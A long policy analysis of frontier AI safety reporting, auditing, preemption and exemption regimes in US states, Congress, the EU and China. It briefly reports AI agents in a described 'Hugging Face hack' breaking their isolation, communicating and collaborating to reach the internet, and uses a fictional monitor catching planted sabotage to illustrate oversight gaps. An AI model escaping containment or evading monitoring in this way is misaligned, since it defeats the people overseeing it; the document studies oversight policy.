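Other places offer whistleblowers more. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and also covers contractors. Illinois bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of its act and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so the protection may cover people who talk to journalists. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for confidential reports.

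### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

An auditor can ask whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough. The answers could differ for Marlow-2, the fictional model whose monitor flags 92% of planted sabotage. If its developer's framework required the monitor to check every code change, a compliance auditor would confirm this from the logs and pass the company. If the framework didn't specify how many alarms staff must review, the auditor would have no breach to record when staff reviewed only 62.5%. Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether a company should rely on a system that, with so few reviewers, catches 57.5% of sabotage.

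From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance. The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must supply the materials the audit needs but may require auditors to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get the redacted copy and may ask to see more.

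Such an audit would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, or reported one it never ran. It would also have given OpenAI and the Midas Project an outside opinion on their dispute. But nothing directs the auditor to judge whether a model is safe.

California has prepared for independent assessment of AI models but does not yet require it. Governor Newsom describes two laws signed in 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom ordered agencies to put both into effect faster than planned. The experts he convened recommended in November that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage, from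 training to deployment.

| Regime | Who checks | The question | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor chosen by the developer | Did the developer comply with the act's framework and transparency rules? | Enacted; applies from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisation | Is the model safe enough? | Enacted; the state is preparing it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor on the state registry | Does the system comply with state law? | Enacted; the state is preparing it |
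| FRONTIER Act | Annual auditor for large developers, plus a licensed verification organisation for very large ones | Compliance, and for the largest also adequacy | Bill |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed | How dangerous is the model? | In force for companies that signed |

The FRONTIER Act would reserve continuing assessment for very large developers, so the scarce experts would assess the companies that have most of the frontier models. A smaller company with an equally capable model would get only the annual audit, or nothing beyond the basic duties if it fell below both tiers.

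None of the twelve frameworks clearly stated how much risk the company would accept, so an assessor has little to measure adequacy against. If each verification organisation sets its own standard, a developer can choose the organisation with the most lenient one. A public minimum would limit how lenient those standards could be, which is the best reason for California to set baseline standards before it makes assessments compulsory.

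Yearly visits may also be too infrequent for models that change every few weeks. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a December proposal to station independent auditors at the companies. They would see far more than a visitor does, but they might come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so the state would probably have to rotate them.

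### The officials who read the reports

A regulator needs people who can recognise a weak test. LawAI doubts that California has enough of them and urges both the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to acquire specialist help. It also finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a developer change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. An internal-use report could therefore accurately describe a serious danger that neither office has clear power to address.

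The office has begun to hire, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works there. But the companies recruit from the same small group. Another co-writer has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, which should make the state's budget for this work steadier, but it still has to compete with the salaries developers pay.

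The EU AI Office is better equipped. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists and lawyers, though they also work on the rest of the AI Act. The Commission set aside about €9 million for outside technical help with safety evaluations and can call on a panel of up to 60 independent scientists. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Its officials can therefore check a doubtful test result by asking for the data or rerunning the test. California officials have no comparable power under SB 53 and would have to persuade the attorney general to investigate if they doubted a published summary.

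The AI Office has a staff of 125, while the companies it oversees have thousands of employees and file long reports under the Code. If the office can't read the reports closely, the EU will have better records than California but won't know much more than California does.

### The federal route: access, pressure and promises

The US government has learned about frontier models without a reporting statute. The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Access can reveal more than a report because officials choose the tests and see the results directly. But a developer might have used the model internally for months before officials get access, and no federal rule requires a report on that period.

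The framework was also less voluntary than the order suggested. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

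This gave Washington more immediate power than any state has. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably answer officials' questions quickly. But neither companies nor the public can see any rule on what officials may ask for or when they will step in. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The internal-use summaries filed under SB 53 are also secret, but the law requiring them is public.

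On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls, which would define what the auditors check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

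The accord could still produce audits a year before Illinois does, which would be useful if the standards are specific and officials see the findings. But without a statute, a company that dismisses its auditor faces no set penalty, and a new administration could drop the accord. Federal officials may have other ways to act, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive public claims.

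### Should disclosure stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point out that companies invented most of what the law now requires, and improved it by watching each other. If a legislature fixes the format in 2025, it may stay the same while the risks change. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* accepts SB 53 largely because the law requires disclosure without prescribing technical methods.

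Supporters of voluntary disclosure can also argue that companies are franker when a report can't be used against them. In May 2026, METR published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models. It was the first to compare the risks of internal use across companies, and no US law required it. Companies also voluntarily disclosed the dozens of loss-of-control incidents that most outsiders know about. If lawyers had checked every sentence for liability, they might have blocked some of these disclosures.

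SB 53 weakens the first argument because it sets a minimum and leaves developers free to publish more, in whatever form they like. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS sees a growing consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the same model.

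The argument that companies are franker when they report voluntarily is stronger, and Anthropic's decision to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework gives it some support. But it assumes that companies will keep volunteering. The four developers that worked with METR did so by choice, and any of them could refuse next year, perhaps because its newest model has done badly on a test. Governments most need reports from the companies that are least willing to provide them. In 2025, even well-known firms with strong reasons to protect their reputations published model cards late, and a less visible developer would feel less pressure to publish.

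A legislature could keep most of the frankness of voluntary disclosure by treating early, honest reports more leniently than late ones and by having companies send the most sensitive details only to officials. It could also require companies to give outside researchers the access that METR got by invitation. Researchers who have used a company's best internal model can tell a government things that neither a voluntary blog post nor a statutory summary is likely to contain.

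## Can one report satisfy several governments?

A developer can publish one safety framework and one transparency report for readers everywhere, but it has to send its confidential reports to each government separately. From January 2027, a large developer with customers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU will have four sets of reporting duties, and none of the four governments accepts a report filed with another.

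A developer with one flagship model will send 12 internal-use summaries a year if California, New York and Illinois all keep to a three-month schedule, and the three summaries sent each quarter will be nearly identical. If the developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, it will also send the AI Office a model report and usually an update every six months. If the model then escapes its operator's control and seriously injures a worker, the developer must notify five offices: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois, and the AI Office. The deadlines range from 72 hours to 15 days.

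A company that publishes one false statement about catastrophic risk on its website could violate all three state laws and owe up to $1 million under each.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Two laws conflict, in the strict sense, only if a company can't obey both. If one is merely stricter, a company that obeys it has obeyed both. Supporters of a single federal law often say it would replace a patchwork of laws, which may differ without conflicting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives replacing the patchwork as one of the bill's purposes.

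| Duty | How the three state laws differ | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York requires the ten subjects "in detail"; the Illinois duty starts in 2028 | One document written to New York's standard |
| Transparency report | Almost no difference | One report on the company's website |
| Internal-use summary | California lets a developer change the schedule by notice; New York has to agree to the change | The same summary, sent to three offices every three months |
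| Incident report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | One account, sent to four offices within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | One audit a year |
| Whistleblower protection | New York and Illinois protect more people than California | One company policy that covers everyone any of the laws protects |

None of these differences is a conflict, and "patchwork" is an exaggerated description of the frontier laws as of December 2026. The duplication is mostly in the confidential filings, and a company could handle much of it by sending the same file to several governments.

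The vague terms are a bigger problem than the deadlines. Officials in two states could disagree about whether a model's deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or whether a framework was detailed enough. A cautious company can report in both states, but it can't be sure its framework will satisfy both offices when they haven't explained what they require.

Conflicts will become more likely if states move from requiring reports to giving orders. For example, California could gain the shutdown power that the governor's experts recommended and use it on a model that hospitals in Illinois rely on. The developer might then have to break its contracts in Illinois to obey California law.

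There is also the political objection that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. A developer that adopts New York's 72-hour deadline nationwide is following a decision that voters in other states had no part in. The objection is reasonable, but it is about who sets the rules, and it would apply even if all the states' rules were easy to follow.

### How substituted compliance works

Legislators in all three states expected that Congress might eventually act, so they let a federal standard replace some of the state duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic procedure in each state:

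1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The developer then satisfies the state duty by meeting the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it also violates state law.

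The last step means that choosing the federal rule can leave a developer worse off. Suppose Congress enacts a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and California designates it. A developer files the declaration, has an incident, and reports it to the federal government on the fifth day. Under California's own rule, it would have had ten days left. Because it chose the federal rule, it has violated both laws. The option suits a company that prefers a single procedure to a longer deadline.

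California and New York let a federal standard replace only their incident reporting requirements. Illinois also lets a federal standard replace its framework and audit requirements. So even if Congress passed an ideal reporting law that didn't preempt state law, developers would still have to send internal-use summaries to California and New York.

None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard yet, and there is little to designate without a federal reporting law. But the states can also designate guidance, so the first plausible candidate may be the minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord. If those standards are public and strict enough, Illinois could consider them for its framework or audit rules. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty, but if Illinois designated the standards, it could enforce them against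 a developer that chose to comply by following them.

Morrison Foerster thinks these provisions are also meant to help state laws survive implied preemption, in which a court finds that Congress intended to displace state law even though the federal statute doesn't mention it. A state law that already gives way to an equivalent federal rule is less likely to interfere with one.

The provisions recognise only federal standards, so a report filed in California doesn't count in New York, even though New York rewrote its law to match California's. If the states amended their laws to accept each other's incident reports and summaries, they would remove more duplication in 2027 than the existing provisions can.

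### Preemption as an exemption

Preemption is the broadest exemption because it removes a state duty from every developer. Developers don't have to file a declaration or show that they obey an equivalent federal rule.

In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on how companies deploy, distribute, offer or use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws.

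The line between development and deployment would be hard to draw. A safety framework covers how a company trains and tests its models, so a rule requiring one seems to regulate development. But a transparency report is due when the company releases a model, so a state could defend that requirement as a rule on distribution. Courts might still be deciding the question when the three years ran out.

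The draft could also leave some developers with no duties. Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft sets a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developer. A laboratory below that threshold would have no federal duties, and for three years states could not regulate how it developed its models. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

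### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The sponsors narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states only from imposing requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that merely use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for the AI systems they buy. Under the last exception, a large state such as California might refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplied the reports that the state could no longer require by law.

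The new clause goes further than the old one in other respects. It has no expiry date, and it protects many more companies than the bill would regulate. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the bar on state rules protects any company that builds or owns an AI model. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties, and no state could impose new duties on it concerning catastrophic risk.

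The part on incident reporting is especially broad because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if they are not catastrophic. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring the maker of a diagnostic tool to report errors that injured patients. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that drafting problems could extend the bill's preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. A court could avoid that result by relying on the heading's reference to frontier AI, but clearer wording would be safer.

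The clause might not displace the laws it was written for. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But the U.S. House bill would prevent states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its duties are not new. If the courts agreed, developers would have federal duties on top of the existing state ones, and the states could not update theirs.

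Timing is another weakness. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the clause did displace the state laws. The states would have to stop enforcing them that day. Transparency reports to the public would be due under federal law immediately, but the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up the channel for reporting incidents and internal-use risks. For almost six months, a developer that lost control of a model might not have to tell any American official unless lives were at imminent risk. Frameworks would not be due until 1 March 2028. Independent verification would start even later, up to a year after the department licensed the first organisation to do it.

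*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that the bill would displace named state laws even though its own rules might not survive review. It also points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's industry-wide whistleblower protections. State whistleblower rules would probably remain in force, since they govern how a company treats its staff and not what it discloses, but an employee in a state without such rules would have little protection.

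### A federal floor

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, instead proposes that compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. States could still pass stricter laws. The federal duties would apply to any developer that had trained a model that reached the 10^26 threshold and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, including the hypothetical laboratory with $30 million in revenue. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

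| Design | State rules it displaces | Must the developer meet a federal rule to benefit? | Can states be stricter? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted compliance (state laws) | Only duties for which the state has designated a federal standard | Yes | Yes | None |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Laws specifically regulating model development | No | Not on development | 3 years |
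| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | No | Not on these subjects | None |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Duties that an equally protective federal rule covers | Yes | Yes | 9 years |

The designs would produce different results if Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an escaped model and California later chose 24 hours, as AB 1 proposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, California's deadline would be unenforceable and the developer would file one report. Under ARI's blueprint, the federal rule would be less protective, so the developer would have to report to California within 24 hours and to the federal government within 72. The drawback of such a floor is that it doesn't produce a single national rule, though it does remove duplicate duties. Someone would also have to decide which rules are equally protective, which is easier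 for a deadline than for the contents of a safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act could fix its worst defects while keeping its single rule. Each state duty could remain in force until the corresponding federal duty began, and lapse only for developers the federal duty covered. This would close both the gap of almost six months and the gap for models just below the threshold, and no developer would have to file twice on the same subject.

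### Congress and the courts in December 2026

Congress has repeatedly considered preemption but has not enacted it. In summer 2025, Obernolte supported a moratorium that, according to LawAI, would have replaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI with essentially nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language by November.

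The FRONTIER Act has more support across parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Democrat. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026 and promised to release the full text later. The preemption clause could therefore change. On the same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced a rival plan.

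Neither plan has much time, because bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be introduced again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork to survive the elections, but they think the elections could bring a federal standard. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats turning their attention to AI's most serious dangers. That shift makes a bill that only removes state rules less likely to pass.

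The Trump administration has also tried to use the courts. In December 2025, the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The second argument is hard to make against frontier reporting laws because there is no federal reporting statute for them to conflict with. A year after the order, SB 53 is still in force.

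### One national rule or state experiment?

The strongest reason for a national rule is expertise. One well-staffed federal office will probably review the summaries better than three states that compete for the same few specialists and receive almost the same summaries. Federal officials can also compare a report with classified intelligence and test results that state officials may not see. The harms these laws cover, such as a pathogen or a large cyberattack, would also cross state borders.

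OpenAI also prefers a national framework, but it wants to build it from state laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of the company's June blueprint, describes it as a plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would remove duplication but keep the duties. It would also suit OpenAI, which already has to comply with these laws and would be protected from stricter ones if Congress fixed the rules at their present level.

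Supporters of state authority can point out that the states passed reporting laws while Congress passed none. The states have also responded to failures more quickly. Within five months of the Hugging Face hack, California had expert recommendations and a bill to cover such incidents. If the FRONTIER Act had already been law, that bill's new reporting rules would have been unenforceable. Differences between state laws can also be instructive. Illinois's law will show whether annual audits find anything, and New York's will show whether developers can produce a useful report in 72 hours. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for this reason.

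Public opinion is harder to judge. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports surveys by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the bill. In these surveys, 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63% of Trahan's felt the same way about their local laws. The wording presupposes that the bill would weaken protection, which is disputed, so the results are weak evidence of how people would view a strong federal replacement.

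On balance, a national rule is worth having, and the expertise argument is a better reason for it than the supposed conflict between state laws. That doesn't mean Congress should remove the state laws first. The duplication in 2027 will inconvenience a few very large companies, but a gap in reporting could leave every government uninformed about an escaped model. The case for letting states experiment also has a weakness, because other states can learn from an experiment only if they can see the results, and most of these reports are confidential.

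### Sharing reports between governments

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and its law already allows the office to share internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

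Narayan uses the Hugging Face hack to show why officials outside New York would want these reports. Most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased internal research model. To test what the agents could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. No transparency report would have covered an unreleased model. A good internal-use summary might have described the test environment, and under this proposal, officials in states with no frontier law could have read the summary.

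The plan has practical difficulties. California and Illinois send their reports to emergency agencies, which would need access to a system built for financial regulators. A records office in another state might not consider itself bound by New York's exemption from disclosure, so the states would probably need a written agreement. Each new recipient would also be another target for thieves. New York could reduce that risk by sharing the security details with only a few offices and the findings more widely.

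Sharing reports would help officials more than developers. A company would still have to file in each state unless California and Illinois agreed to accept a report on the platform in place of a separate filing. If they did, one upload could replace three quarterly filings, and a common format such as the one Delaney and colleagues propose would make that easier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could instead opt in to receive the incident and internal-use reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. They could also sue for penalties, although a state's case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. One filing could then reach up to fifty states, more than is possible under the current state laws. But the reports would go to attorneys general, who enforce the law, and the bill would give New York's AI office and California's emergency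 agency no right to see them.

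## Should developers that report get every available exemption from other rules?

Substituted compliance and preemption reduce the number of risk reports a developer has to file. A more ambitious idea is to reduce the other duties of developers that report. The fullest version would still require every developer of a critical model to report, and officials would by default grant those developers every exemption from other obligations that existing law allows.

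Reporting would stay compulsory, so a developer couldn't avoid it by turning down the exemptions. Because exemptions would be the default, officials would have to justify refusing one, whereas companies normally have to justify their requests. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act works this way. A Chinese draft law and several US proposals each contain part of the idea, and their details suggest a much narrower version would be safer.

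### What officials can waive

An agency can waive a rule only if a legislature has given it that power. Agencies have the most freedom with their own guidance, which doesn't bind companies as a regulation does. They have less freedom with regulations, because the underlying statute often limits when they can grant exemptions. They can't waive another government's law or an injured person's right to sue.

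| Obligation | Can officials waive it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance from 2011 on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models | Yes | An agency can withdraw or narrow its own guidance |
| Federal vehicle rules that assume a human driver | Conditionally | Officials must first make the findings that the statute requires |
| A lender's duty to tell a rejected applicant why | Conditionally | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself contains the duty and allows only exceptions that serve the Act's purposes |
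| Fines under the EU AI Act for a developer in a regulatory sandbox | Conditionally | The developer must follow the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith, and it still pays for damage to others |
| A state's consumer-protection law | Not by a federal agency | Only the state or an act of Congress can remove it |
| An injured person's right to sue for negligence | No | Only a legislature can restrict it |

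*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that two business groups and a think tank raised the first three when the White House asked which federal rules were holding back AI.

Conditional waivers don't fit well with a default of granting exemptions to every developer that reports. If a statute requires officials to find that an exemption is safe or in the public interest, they have to examine the case. An official who approved every request from a company that had filed its risk report would have skipped that step, and a court could strike down the exemption. A policy of granting "every exemption that existing law allows" would therefore cover fewer exemptions than the phrase suggests.

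The officials who receive reports are also different from those who can grant exemptions. SB 53 sends incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's disaster agency, which has no control over lending or vehicle rules. Federal agencies control those rules, but they have no right to see the reports.

### The Chinese scholars' draft

The most complete attempt to combine compulsory reports with relief is a draft AI law that six Chinese legal scholars and an engineer published in March 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, wrote 96 articles on subjects from copyright to self-driving cars. The heaviest duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as any of the following:

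- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws and regulations specify

The article gives no figures for foundation models, so officials would have to set the level. The critical AI category is also much wider than the one in US frontier laws. A model that sets the order in which a hospital treats patients could be critical AI because of what it does, even if its training used very little compute.

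Officials would identify critical AI and notify the provider, which would then have seven working days to register. Article 54 requires developers and providers to assess the risks at least once a year, either themselves or through an outside organisation, to correct any problems, and to report to the authorities. Under the draft's general rules, an assessment must cover possible bias, effects on the public and on individuals, whether the system went through any required ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the risk.

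Under Article 55, companies must also tell users about security risks they discover. Article 56 requires them to have an emergency plan and to report any security incident to the authorities promptly, though it sets no deadline in hours or days. Officials could carry out random inspections and tests, so they wouldn't have to rely on the companies' reports alone.

Under Article 66, which provides the first kind of relief, officials would have to offer easier terms, incentives or relief from liability to companies that join a supervised pilot. The relief can apply to entry conditions, risk assessment, auditing and legal liability. Including risk assessment departs from the principle that reporting stays compulsory. A company in a pilot might report less than its competitors, even though officials run pilots to learn from the results.

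For a serious violation, the draft allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and officials can bar managers from senior posts. Article 93 lets officials reduce or waive these penalties if the company had an effective compliance system, cooperated with the investigation, corrected the problem and accepted punishment. Criminal penalties can also be reduced for developers and providers that have such a system and admit guilt.

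A company that benefits from Article 93 must still obey the rule it broke and compensate its victims. Under Article 85, the provider of critical AI that harms someone is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. The government gives up some of its power to punish without weakening victims' claims, which is probably the best idea in the draft. Article 66 is less clear, because relief from "legal liabilities" could cover those claims too.

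Article 95 excludes personal use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the law, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. These exclusions could exempt many of the models that Article 50 was written to cover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists open-source exemptions among the six pillars of China's approach to AI. Both companies publish model weights. If that makes a model "free and open-source", a developer could avoid the yearly assessment by publishing the weights of its most capable model. The draft doesn't define "free and open-source", and Article 90 has a separate liability rule for open-source foundation models, which would be unnecessary if the law never applied to them.

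The research exclusion in the Chinese draft has no clear boundary either. A company could describe an internal model as research even while its engineers relied on it every day. Kwon and Casper (2026) find a similar weakness in some frontier AI rules from 2025, which don't make clear where exempt research ends and internal operational use begins.

The draft never became an official bill. According to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), later official plans referred more vaguely to legislation for AI's "healthy development", which many observers read as a pause. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that China's government has published no draft of its own and that the scholars' proposals have no legal effect.

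On 3 November 2026, an official at China's main planning agency said the government would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that there is still no national AI law. In October, scholars at Zhejiang University had published a newer draft of an AI law, which responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) describes a second version that adds detail on AI agents, including who is responsible when an agent orders the wrong meal.

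The idea of relief also still has support. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng recommends regulatory sandboxes and some tolerance for errors that companies correct.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules that affect their AI products. It has not become law. The process would work like this:

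1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names the rules it wants waived, describes the foreseeable risks, and explains why the benefits outweigh them.
2. Within 14 days, the White House office sends the application to each agency responsible for one of the rules. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the office presumes that it has no objection.
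3. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the White House office, which can overrule the agency.
4. The company signs an agreement on how it will reduce the risks, and the waiver takes effect for two years.

A company can renew the waiver four times, for a total of ten years. The White House office must approve each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and can't correct the breach. The office can also propose waivers itself. Kraus points out that if an agency rejected one of these, the office could decide its own appeal.

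The waivers cover agency regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages. This can make a waiver less useful than it looks. For example, a lender could get a waiver of the regulation on explaining credit refusals and still have to give reasons, because a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires them.

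The bill is a partial version of the bargain, because companies with waivers would have to report on them. Each company would send three reports in the first two years, covering unexpected risks, harm to consumers and the benefits of the waiver. It would also have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer. These reports cover the product that receives the waiver, so they are more relevant to the exemption than a frontier developer's report on catastrophic risk would be.

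The wording of the incident rule leaves some gaps. The 72 hours start when the incident occurs, so the deadline could pass before the company learns of the incident. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi might not count as a consumer. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as likely physical harm to a consumer's property. That wouldn't include a wrongly refused mortgage, though the refusal might still count as an unfair trade practice.

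### Immunity in exchange for disclosure or certification

U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, is another bill that has not become law. It would make a developer immune from civil lawsuits over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish a model card before release, covering training data sources, test results, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification before release, including the system prompt and the guiding documents the company used in training.

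These conditions are stricter than SB 53's in two ways. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new way for the product to fail, which SB 53 doesn't require.

The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, quotes her as saying that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity", because it requires developers to disclose model specifications so that professionals can make informed choices about their tools. But an injured client could still go uncompensated. Suppose a doctor checks a model's published limitations, follows its advice on a dose,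 and harms a patient because of an error nobody had noticed. The developer is immune if it met the conditions. The patient can sue the doctor, but gets nothing if a court finds that the doctor acted reasonably. Without the Act, the patient might have recovered damages from the developer.

A developer that updates late also loses its immunity only if the delay causes the harm. A company that kept quiet about a serious flaw for six months would keep its immunity unless the flaw hurt someone after the 30 days had passed.

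California's SB 813 began as a similar trade, except that a developer would have earned protection through certification by a private body. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

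That change made a large difference to injured people. Immunity ends the lawsuit, however careless the developer was. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so a presumption may change the result only when the evidence is thin. The Chinese scholars' draft has the opposite presumption for critical AI and requires the provider to prove that it was not at fault.

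The bill then shifted towards public standards. The January 2026 version would have created a state AI standards and safety commission alongside the independent verification organisations, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

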